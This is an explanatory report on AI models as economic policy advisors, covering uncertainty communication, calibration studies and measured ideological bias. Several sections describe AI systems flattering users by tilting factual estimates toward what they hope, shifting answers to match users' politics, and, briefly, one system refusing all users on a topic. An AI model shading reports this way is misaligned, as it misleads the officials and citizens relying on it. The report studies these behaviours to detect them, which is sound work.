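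A finance minister cares about the interest bill but doesn't set the interest rate. The British Treasury can overrule the Bank of England only in extreme economic circumstances. It is more useful for the advisor to discuss what she controls. If £500 billion of government debt carries a rate that moves with the Bank's, the advisor could write: "The rate is the Bank's decision. Each extra percentage point would cost you about £5 billion a year, and the tax cut in your programme makes a rise more likely. You could delay the cut or pay for it with savings elsewhere." The advisor can work towards the programme's goals without endorsing them. But programmes often promise both lower taxes and lower debt, so the advisor should say which promise each option would undermine.

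A citizen has no mandate or programme, and may be asking as a voter or as a borrower. The advisor can address both: "An interest rate rise would slow price increases but probably lead to some job losses. If you think the job losses would be worse than the higher prices, you have a reason to oppose it. If you have a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage, each extra percentage point costs you about £2,000 a year."

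The case for volunteering a recommendation is weakest when the user is a citizen. Unlike a minister, whose staff can check an answer, a citizen may have only the chatbot, and millions of others may be getting the same reply in the weeks before an election. But if a citizen states their priorities and asks which policy fits them, the advisor should answer directly.

### Fitting advice to the asker's views

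The three clients got different advice from the same forecasts. If an advisor also adjusts the forecasts to suit the client, the advice goes wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models how this could happen. An AI knows more than the person it advises about some fact that matters to her, such as the size of the multiplier. Its objective rewards both accuracy and how well off she believes she is, so it has a reason to shift its advice towards what she would like to be true. That objective is plausible because developers train AI models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like agreeable answers.

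A simplified version of the idea (these equations are an illustration, not Egorov and Sonin's own) shows when the tilt is large. Let t be the true multiplier, e the multiplier that the minister expects, h the one she hopes for and m the one the AI reports. She takes the report at face value and gives it weight w, so afterwards she believes (1 − w)e + wm. The AI picks m to minimise

(m − t)² + k(her belief afterwards − h)²

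where k is how much it cares about pleasing her. The solution is

tilt = m − t = kw[w(h − t) + (1 − w)(h − e)] ÷ (1 + kw²)

The tilt depends on how far her hopes are from the truth and from her own expectations. The table uses a true multiplier of 0.4, with k = 1 and w = 0.5.

| She hopes for | She expects | AI reports | She then believes | With an accurate report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
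| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

A minister who already expects what she hopes for gets a tilt of 0.12, while one who hopes for 1.0 but expects 0.4 gets a tilt of 0.24. Egorov and Sonin also conclude that political distortion matters most when people's preferences and prior beliefs diverge. The usual worry about echo chambers is the reverse, that people hear what they already believe. The first minister ends up furthest from the truth, but mostly because she started furthest from it. The other two began with the right answer and moved apart after consulting the same AI. In the full model, too, people mistake accommodation for information when they underestimate the AI's incentive to accommodate them, and they become more polarised about facts.

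Being well informed helps. If the minister who expects 0.4 and hopes for 1.0 knows the subject, and so gives the report a weight of only 0.25, the AI reports 0.54 instead of 0.64.

A sophisticated reader can subtract the predictable political part of the AI's report, but Egorov and Sonin find that she still learns less because the AI's messages respond less to the facts. In the illustration, when the true multiplier rises by 0.1, the report rises by only 0.08, so rounding or vague wording can more easily hide a real difference. A reader's sophistication can even make the AI's messages worse, probably because a reader who corrects for muted reports reacts more strongly to each one, so the AI gains more by shading it.

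Their model also suggests a way to test a real advisor without knowing the true answer. A tester varies what the asker hopes for and what she expects, separately, and compares the replies. An honest advisor's estimate wouldn't change in either case. In the illustration, raising her hope by 1 raises the reported multiplier by 0.4, while raising her expectation by 1 lowers it by 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives 1 − w = 0.5, so w is 0.5. The report's responsiveness to the facts is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8.

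Tailoring advice to the asker therefore helps when the advisor adjusts the weights, but it does harm if the estimates change too. In *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, changing a voter's position on a single policy swung the models' party recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 7 points for traits such as gender or region. Voters want much of this responsiveness from such advice, though a party can share a voter's goals and still propose policies that won't achieve them. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT also inferred users' politics from earlier statements and adjusted its answers to unrelated questions, which is harder to defend.

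The conditional recommendation also carries some of this risk. A minister who tells the advisor that she cares a lot about unemployment has also revealed that she probably hopes for a large multiplier. OpenAI's Spec makes this harder by telling models to use memories and past conversations to understand people's preferences, as Newsroom America describes, while forbidding them to guess which perspective someone wants. A practical solution is for the advisor to produce the estimates in a separate session that contains nothing about the minister, then apply her weights.

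### When to give a flat answer

Critics say balanced answers are often a way of avoiding trouble, and sometimes they are right. *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* makes this charge about voting advice, where models repeat parties' claims instead of evaluating them, to avoid seeming biased. If a party says its tax cut will pay for itself, a voter needs to know whether it will. An answer is evasive when it leaves out something the advisor knows that could change the client's decision. By that standard, a conditional recommendation is evasive only if its conditions don't change the answer.

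An advisor should recommend a policy without hedging when every defensible model, and every reasonable way the client could weigh the goals, leads to the same choice. In Turkey in 2021, for example, inflation was close to 20 percent and the central bank's interest rate was 19 percent. President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, wanted the rate lower. The bank cut it to 14 percent by December, and official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices account for part of that, but they also rose in the euro area, where inflation peaked below 11 percent.

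If a Turkish official had asked in September 2021 whether to cut rates to bring inflation down, the advisor should have answered, "No. A cut would very probably push inflation up." Keynesian and new classical economists explain inflation differently, but nearly all of them would have predicted the same direction. A few "neo-Fisherian" economists argue that holding rates low for years eventually lowers inflation, and the advisor could have mentioned their view in a sentence. It wouldn't have needed to ask how to weigh different goals, because the official had already stated the goal. It should still have given a range for how far inflation might rise. If the official had said that the president would accept higher inflation for faster growth before an election, "no" would not have been enough, because the answer would have depended on how much inflation the president was willing to accept.

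## How readers respond to stated uncertainty

Even the flat "no" to the Turkish official needed a range, but many advisors worry that giving a range makes them look as if they don't know their subject. In experiments, numerical ranges reduced trust very little, while vague caveats reduced it noticeably more.

### Ranges and vague caveats

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the most thorough test, a set of five experiments with 5,780 people, nearly all in Britain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing one estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only that number. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

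| | Number only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two columns could be due to chance, but the caveat lowered trust in the number by a full point. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a caveat lowered it by 0.55. Compared with readers who saw only the number, the average reader who saw a range would rank at about the 44th percentile of trust, and the average reader who saw a caveat at about the 29th. The caveat also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly lowered it at all.

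A caveat without numbers leaves readers to guess how large the error might be, and they may guess too high. But readers don't look very closely at ranges. In the second experiment, halving or doubling the range made no clear difference to how uncertain people thought the number was. Few people know whether 142,000 is a wide range for unemployment, so an advisor should explain what the width means, for example "unemployment may hardly have fallen at all".

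The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not measurably lower trust in the number. Leaving out the central estimate lowered trust by about half a point, and so did writing "116,000 (±99,000)", which gives the same information as the first format. The ± format did not clearly lower trust in the next experiment, so its effect in the third may be a fluke. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers think the number was less certain.

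Ranges also worked on a contested subject, migration, which 1,050 people read about in the fourth experiment. Those hostile to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty as everyone else did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real BBC News article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, and some versions added a range of 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The range did not measurably reduce trust, though these readers had volunteered for the survey and already thought well of the statisticians.

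*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test with 10,519 people in several countries. Giving a range around a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a later experiment, saying only that uncertainty existed lowered trust in both.

None of the ways of stating uncertainty that van der Bles and colleagues tested made people trust a number or its source significantly more than giving the number alone. An advisor therefore can't expect to gain trust by stating uncertainty, at least in the short run. Their experiments concerned present facts, such as how many people are out of work. A forecast is different because readers eventually see whether it was right.

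### What happens when a forecast misses

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, followed readers through a forecast and its failure. Taylor cites their work on how fragile point forecasts are. Participants from a representative British sample predicted inflation in a simulated economy and earned more for accurate answers. They saw the central bank's forecast either as a single line or as a fan chart. Then they saw actual inflation, which missed the forecast by a random amount, and finally an updated forecast. (The paper mentions 1,600 participants, but each did two rounds and the analysis has 1,598 observations, so there were probably about 800 people.)

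| What participants had just seen | Share within half a point of the best possible forecast |
|---|---|
| Twelve years of past inflation | 65% |
| The bank's forecast | 90% |
| Actual inflation | 65% |
| The bank's updated forecast | 84% |

These figures are for inflation in the last year of the forecast. One miss eliminated the entire effect of the bank's first forecast, and the updated forecast didn't fully restore it.

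At first, the inflation expectations of people who saw the fan chart were about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than those of people who saw the single line. After inflation came in well above the bank's forecast and moved away from its longer-term forecast, the fan chart group's expectations were about 0.25 points closer than the other group's. McMahon and colleagues call the fan chart an "insurance policy" for the bank's reputation.

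The fan chart helps only when the forecast misses badly. Averaged over all the misses, its advantage was about 0.01 points, which is smaller than its initial disadvantage and could be due to chance. After the updated forecast, the two groups no longer differed significantly. A fan chart is therefore worth using if large misses do much more harm than small ones, which seems likely for a central bank whose forecasts missed as badly as the Bank of England's did in 2022.

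McMahon and colleagues measured how closely people followed the bank's forecasts, not how much they said they trusted the bank. Following the forecasts was always sensible in the simulation because they were the best possible. If a real bank's model is wrong, people ought to follow its forecasts less closely after one misses, and a fan chart might delay that.

An earlier laboratory experiment by Rholes and Petersen (2020) is less favourable to ranges. Participants' predictions affected the simulated economy. Adding a range to the central bank's forecast led to larger errors, made people less sure of their own predictions and lowered the credibility of the bank's projections. When expectations drive inflation, a forecast that everyone believes can help bring about the inflation it predicts. An AI model that millions of people ask about inflation might have this effect, although advice to one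 minister does not.

Readers also judge forecasters mainly on their latest results. *Building Central Bank Credibility* (McMahon and Rholes, 2024) reports an experiment in which this recency bias was especially strong after poor forecasts. An advisor whose last forecast failed could show its longer record alongside the failure, though that remedy is untested.

Readers imagine a range even when none is given. In a separate part of their study, McMahon and colleagues showed charts to 300 members of the public and 75 experts. A chart with a single line contains no information about uncertainty, yet half the public thought it showed little. More than three quarters gave a probability, though the chart didn't contain enough information to work one out. With a fan chart, about half worked out the probability correctly.

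McMahon and colleagues found that people's ranges for inflation were far too narrow. They told participants to choose limits that would "almost certainly" contain inflation, but most chose a range narrower than the one that had held the middle half of past outcomes. A fan chart covering 90 percent of outcomes widened participants' ranges by about a tenth of the width of that historical range. A 70 percent fan chart had no reliable effect at first, which is a reason to prefer 90 percent ranges.

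### How officials use confidence intervals

Most of these readers were members of the public, but Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the two banks' headquarters and on video calls. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were aid agency staff and researchers.

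Participants said how much they thought a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They then saw results from new studies, with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals, and gave a new answer. By Bayes' rule, someone whose beliefs follow a normal curve should give a new study this much weight:

weight = (spread of prior belief)² ÷ [(spread of prior belief)² + (error of the study)²]

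Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with a spread of 1, and a study finds a gain of 5. If the study's error is also 1, she should give its result a weight of 0.5 and revise her estimate to 3.5. If its error is 3, the weight is 0.1 and she should revise her estimate only to 2.3. Vivalt and Coville found that participants adjusted too little for such differences in error, a bias they call *variance neglect*. Participants also revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

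The evidence for variance neglect is suggestive. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the three main regressions, though estimates for individual participants support it more strongly. Officials do take some account of intervals. When 308 participants allocated a small amount of real aid money, wide intervals reduced the share they gave to cash payments by 8.4 percentage points and raised the share for further research by 5.7 points.

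Small biases can add up over several studies. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after six typical studies, their participants would expect a gain of 4.5 points, with a 95 percent range 2.2 points wide. A perfect Bayesian would expect a gain of 4.1 points, with a range 3.2 points wide. Policymakers' biases were not significantly stronger than researchers', but policymakers initially expected larger effects and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programmes.

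Presentation seems to help. In follow-up experiments, 877 online workers could spend tokens on the results of a study. The table shows their average offers and what someone using Bayes' rule would have offered.

| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| Using Bayes' rule | 39.8 | 4.9 |
| Told the 95% interval | 22.4 | 17.4 |
| Told the sample size | 25.9 | 14.6 |

People were better at telling precise studies from imprecise ones when they saw sample sizes. They also offered more for a 99 percent interval than for a 95 percent interval that gave the same information, so many of them probably didn't understand what the percentage meant.

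Officials also appear to care about sample size. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) found that Brazilian mayors and other municipal officials would pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. The 764 officials in the experiment valued studies with larger samples more highly.

### When an AI model writes the answer

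*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compares AI models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in the same answers. The paper calls the difference the *calibration gap*. If a model's internal probabilities imply a 60 percent chance that an answer is right, and readers put the chance at 80 percent, the gap is 20 points. In experiments with multiple-choice and short-answer questions, readers tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra text did not improve accuracy.

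They also measured a *discrimination gap*, which is how much worse readers are than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewording the explanations to match the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. Putting the same caveat on every answer could reduce the calibration gap by making readers warier overall, but it wouldn't help them spot the wrong answers.

To see why the second gap matters, suppose an AI advisor and a minister's economists are each right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Whenever the minister doesn't follow the AI, she follows the economists.

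| Follows the AI when it is right | Follows the AI when it is wrong | Follows it overall | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 40% | 75% | about 80% |

General suspicion gains her nothing. Her decisions improve only if her doubts fall mostly on the wrong answers.

In "I'm Not Sure, But..." (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person caveats such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These results may not carry over fully to economic advice, because the likely effects of a tax cut are harder to score than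 health questions with known answers.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people who rated answers for use in training AI models preferred text without expressions of uncertainty. Training a model on those ratings could therefore teach it to sound surer than it should.

### Being trusted and deserving trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be for people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, rather than simply to trust more. By that standard, a caveat succeeds when it lowers trust in a doubtful estimate. The caveats in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues did harm only if they led readers to think the unemployment figure was less reliable than it was.

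Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, of Stanford and Dartmouth, asked 24 AI models 30 political questions, including one about school vouchers, and had more than 10,000 Americans compare the answers. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the questions.

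When the researchers then instructed models to be neutral, readers saw less slant in the new answers, rated them higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant especially among Republicans.

The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Such wording suits the death penalty, on which people may agree about the facts and still disagree about the policy. It would create false balance on a lopsided question, such as whether the 2017 tax bills would raise US debt. A developer who aimed only for good ratings could end up with an advisor that calls every question complex. Hall similarly warns that neutrality is "not a panacea" and that what users think is neutral may not be correct.

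Readers can also lose trust in an advisor for reasons unrelated to its answers. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Telling people beforehand, in a short message, that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 percent, and they argued back more. An advisor can cite figures and sources that a suspicious reader can check, though careful wording can't prevent accusations of bias.

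### Order, length and number format

| What the advisor should do | Evidence | Tested on officials? |
|---|---|---|
| Put the range straight after the central estimate | van der Bles and colleagues | No, British public |
| Give a 90 percent range, not a 70 percent one | McMahon and colleagues | No, British public |
| Give the sample size as well as the interval | Vivalt and Coville; Hjort and colleagues | Partly. Brazilian officials valued larger samples, but only online workers compared the formats |
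| Add the range that holds the middle half of outcomes | Vivalt and Coville | Yes, in a mixed group with aid staff and researchers |
| Cut explanations that add no evidence | Steyvers and colleagues | No |
| Write "I'm not sure" only about doubtful claims | Kim and colleagues | No |

The advice on order is the least certain, because none of these experiments compared putting the estimate first with putting the range first. In the temperature question behind the fourth row, people who saw both a confidence interval and the middle-half range moved further towards the new evidence than people who saw only the confidence interval. The extra range is therefore useful when officials pay too little attention to evidence, but it could backfire when they already overreact to it.

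An advisor can add a second range in a few words and still keep the explanation short. If 0.4 to 1 percent is a 90 percent range for the tax cut's effect on output, the advisor can write: "The cut would raise output by about 0.7 percent. There is a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 0.4 and 1, and an even chance that it is between 0.6 and 0.8."

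## How well current AI models handle contested economic questions

An AI model's 90 percent range helps a minister only if the true value falls within such ranges about 90 percent of the time. Researchers have begun to check whether this holds for economic questions, and whether models lean towards one school of economics or one kind of policy. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they measured different things.

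### Voting like an economist

In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek about 885 statements from the Clark Center's polls of prominent economists. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist, give a sentence or two of reasoning and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. They compared the models' responses with 45,983 responses from 179 economists.

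| | Economists | Economists who gave an opinion | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | | Not offered |
| Mean confidence | 5.78 | | 7.47 |

The models almost never answered "strongly agree", yet they reported more confidence than the economists and answered "uncertain" half as often. Gürdal and Torul suspect that training for neutrality makes models less likely to choose the strongest label. When they compared the models' written reasoning with sample justifications for each answer, about 22 percent of it resembled the samples for "strongly agree". This is weak evidence, because they didn't run the same comparison on the economists' comments, which might also have looked more extreme than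 the economists' answers.

The benchmark in this study is the most common expert vote, which may be wrong. If 40 percent of economists agree with a statement and the rest split among the other answers, a model that answers "uncertain" is marked wrong. Gemini 3 Flash matched the most common vote most often, on 65 percent of statements, and Grok 4.1 least often, on 45 percent. The economists matched it 52 percent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better. So the models are good at predicting the most common view among economists, which is useful for reporting disagreement but doesn't mean they are better than economists at economics.

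The models did worse on questions that divided the economists. For each one-point increase in the standard deviation of the economists' votes on the five-point scale, the models' average error rose by about 0.43 points. Some of this increase comes from the test's design, because the most common vote is harder to guess when votes are spread out. The models also did worse on newer questions, but that trend mostly disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided the economists were.

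On the most contested third of the statements, two models gave the same answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two economists. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. A minister who asks three chatbots about rent control therefore learns little more than she would from one. All 15 models also matched American economists more often than European ones.

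### How much their confidence is worth

If a confidence of 8 out of 10 means an 80 percent chance of matching the experts, we can use the Brier score to grade the models' stated confidence. The last column shows the score each model would have got if it had stated its overall match rate as its confidence every time.

| | Mean confidence | Matched the top vote | Brier score | Score with a constant answer |
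|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67% | 64% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65% | 59% | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 61% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 | 84% | 45% | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Economists | 58% | 52% | 0.32 | 0.25 |

All 15 models would have scored better with the constant answer, though nobody knows their match rate in advance. The economists' poor score is misleading because they were rating their confidence in a claim rather than predicting their colleagues' votes. A confident dissenter therefore counts as badly calibrated even if she is right. The same objection applies less strongly to the models, since their disagreements with the majority rarely come from independent research.

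An overconfident model can still be useful if its confidence is higher when it is right. On the most contested third of statements, Grok 4's chance of matching the experts rose by about 16 percentage points with each extra point of confidence. The rise was 7 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and close to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A minister could use Grok 4's confidence ratings to decide which answers to check first, but Gemini's ratings would be almost useless for this.

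Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on questions with known answers. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), it tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score among 15 models, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and saying they were guessing, and one of Google's newest models came last. The 200 questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books and facts that no model could know, but no economics, and good calibration on them evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration on topics like the minimum wage.

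*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports worse results. For five of the six frontier models it covers, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence also differed so much between models that a rating of 9 was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. The task was guessing writers' ages, which is very different from analyzing fiscal policy, but the results are another reason to check a model's confidence against its accuracy before relying on it.

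### Predicting which way an effect went

Unlike a vote, which records opinions, a study can measure whether a policy raised or lowered something. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) began with 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals. Without seeing the results, four AI models stated what effect a supporter of government intervention would expect and what effect a supporter of free markets would expect. The researchers counted a finding as contested if the majority answers for the two sides differed, as they might for the effect of a minimum wage on employment.

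This produced 1,056 contested findings. Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications. One accepted 94 percent and the other 98 percent, though approving a label is easier than choosing one independently. Twenty models then read a description of each setting and predicted the result.

| Share of predictions that were right | 13 closed models | 7 open models |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontested findings | 74.5% | 63.8% |
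| All contested findings | 60.8% | 51.7% |
| Contested, result fits intervention | 72.5% | 66.1% |
| Contested, result fits free markets | 64.1% | 51.9% |

The second row is lower than the two below it because 178 contested results matched neither side's expectation. Many of these studies presumably found no clear effect or a mixed one. Judging by the averages, the closed models got only about a fifth of these results right. An advisor that made the same errors would tell a minister that a policy helps or hurts when the best study found that it does neither.

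Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the result fitted intervention. The other three, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, were 0.4 to 3.3 points more accurate when it fitted free markets. Not all Claude models shared this pattern, as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 12.8 points more accurate when the result fitted intervention. The average gap was largest in healthcare (20 points) and welfare (15) and smallest in trade (1), though trade had only 38 findings.

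Figures from Lee and colleagues weaken the case that most models are biased towards intervention. Of the 878 contested results that fitted one side, 57.7 percent fitted intervention, compared with 59.5 percent of the models' predictions that fitted one side. The predictions therefore leaned towards intervention by only 1.8 percentage points more than the results did.

Guessing in line with the evidence is enough to create the gap. Suppose a model knows 32 percent of the answers and guesses the rest, choosing intervention 57.7 percent of the time. Its accuracy would be

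results that fit intervention: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.577 = 71%

results that fit free markets: 0.32 + 0.68 × 0.423 = 61%

The actual averages across the 20 models were 70.3 and 59.8 percent. Lee and colleagues matched the two groups of findings for difficulty and still found a gap of 9.5 points. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the model would still guess in the same proportions.

The direction of the mistakes is a better test, because this imaginary guesser would make about 146 mistakes in each direction. Among the closed models, mistakes favouring intervention outnumbered those favouring markets by an average of 2.3 percent of all mistakes. GPT-5.2 had a ten-point accuracy gap, but its mistakes were almost evenly balanced. The open models leaned further towards intervention, by 7.3 percent, while Claude Opus 4.6 leaned towards markets by 10.2 percent. The evidence of a tilt towards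 intervention is therefore modest for the open models and weak for the best closed ones.

The accuracy gap still matters to a minister whose policy works as free-market economists expect, because she is more likely to get a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the published findings may be lopsided, since researchers choose what to study and journals choose what to print. They tested two models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests. Both models showed the gap before this training, and it grew afterward. Adding one related finding to the prompt as an example did not reliably remove the gap.

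### The weights behind a verdict

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini's preferences instead of its knowledge. Chupilkin told the model that it was a minister or central bank governor and gave it a policy to score, with staff projections for seven outcomes, each at one of two levels. The model scored the policy from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt). He ran all 128 combinations of outcomes 100 times for each of five policies, collecting 64,000 scores.

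| Worse outcome | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Higher unemployment | −15.9 |
| More pollution | −14.5 |
| Gini index of inequality up 2 points instead of down 2 | −14.3 |
| Greater risk of bank stress | −12.7 |
| Public debt at 90 percent of GDP instead of under 60 | −9.0 |
| Inflation at 5 percent instead of 2 | −7.1 |
| Growth 0.5 points above the baseline instead of 2 | −2.9 |

The model's penalties for unemployment and inflation are implicit policy weights, and they changed with the decision. It penalized unemployment three times as heavily as inflation when judging a fiscal stimulus, but only 1.4 times as heavily when judging an interest rate. One would hope for roughly this shift from a central banker. The four other models that judged the stimulus also reacted most to unemployment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered the score by 42 points for higher unemployment and by 2 for higher inflation.

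The ranking depends on how large a change Chupilkin chose for each outcome. A four-point swing in the Gini index within two years would be enormous, while both growth outcomes were favorable. Each percentage point of inflation lowered the score by 2.4 points, and each percentage point of lost growth lowered it by 2.0, so those two effects are closer in size than the ranking implies. No people scored the same scenarios for comparison, and a conservative finance minister might also fear unemployment most. The label "left leaning" is therefore less well supported than the finding that a model asked only for a verdict applies weights it doesn't state.

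### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gürdal and Torul report the opposite tilt, toward market-oriented economists. They classed economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented, and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as more interventionist. On the same statement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to match a market-oriented economist than one from elsewhere, and 1.9 points more likely to match an interventionist one than one from elsewhere. The difference between the two groups is about one extra match in fifty statements. Ten of the 15 models leaned toward the market-oriented group, while GPT-5.2 matched both groups at similar rates.

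A university is also only a rough guide to an economist's views. Richard Thaler works at Chicago, though he made his name by showing how markets and people depart from rationality. When Gürdal and Torul compared reasoning instead of votes, 14 of the 15 models were closer to MIT's Daron Acemoglu than to Hoover's John Cochrane, although Claude had written the answers for both men.

The three studies measured how much models agree with people, what factual errors they make, and which outcomes they prefer. The same model can lean in different directions on these measures. For example, it could agree with a Chicago economist that rent control reduces supply, wrongly predict that a health programme worked, and reject an interest rate rise because it would eliminate jobs.

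The studies also tested different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 leans slightly towards markets in both its votes in Gürdal and Torul's study and its errors in Lee and colleagues' study, and GPT-5.2 is close to neutral in both. Much of the lean towards intervention in Lee and colleagues' study comes from open models and older closed ones. Chupilkin's models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Each kind of bias needs a different remedy. A model that imposes its own preferences should use the client's weighting of the outcomes instead, one that gets facts wrong should check the actual studies, and one that favors a single school of economics should also present the other schools' views.

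### Changing the answer to suit the user

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing flattery on economic policy. The researchers wrote 450 policy dilemmas, including some on the economy and welfare, and gave 13 models a neutral news item about each. Some prompts added a political profile of the user, an opinion, or both. Three AI judges scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

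All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the user's profile, even when the user had expressed no opinion. The gap between left-wing and right-wing profiles was 15.8 points for Kimi K2.5 and 4.0 for Mistral Small 3.2. Models that reacted strongly to a profile tended to react weakly to a stated opinion, and Kimi moved away from the user's opinion. A developer that tested only profiles or only stated opinions could easily miss the problem.

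The judges also flagged one-sided answers.

| Share of answers | Neither | Profile | Opinion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated one position as the only defensible one | 18% | 30% | 38% | 49% |
| Left out one side's facts or arguments | 9% | 20% | 28% | 39% |

The prompt asked for "an opinion" and, when it included a user profile, told the model to write for that user, which invites some tailoring. Most of the models were small or open. When people rescored 100 answers, their ratings correlated only moderately with the judges' (0.63). The scores also don't separate tailored recommendations from tailored estimates.

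In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) tested six systems in 7,500 longer conversations, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with users on both sides, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Claude took a position for 35 percent of strongly conservative users but almost nobody else. On climate change, five of the six systems gave every user the same answer. None of the topics was economic, but if economics follows the same pattern, an advisor will probably give every user the same answer on whether the 2017 tax bills would raise debt and adjust its answer on the minimum wage to the user's politics.

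A user's wording can also influence an answer, even if she reveals nothing about herself. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compares the effect of a user's biography with that of contested terms and slanted premises. Economic questions often contain both, such as when a minister asks how much "tax relief" hard-pressed families need.

### What developers measure

Anthropic has published political bias results for each of its models since February 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the current test, which uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides on 150 topics. A Claude model grades whether both sides got answers of similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed on 98.3 percent of pairs, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1 percent of prompts, down from 5.1 percent. The gain came from requests for humorous stories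 and persuasive writing, which finance ministries have little need for.

Fortune reported that in an earlier round, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. The choice of grader matters. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, when used as a grader, sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, and the two graders differed most on Llama 4.

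OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that GPT-5 showed 30 percent less measured bias than earlier models, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics. If one in a hundred were political, up to 1 percent of those could be biased.

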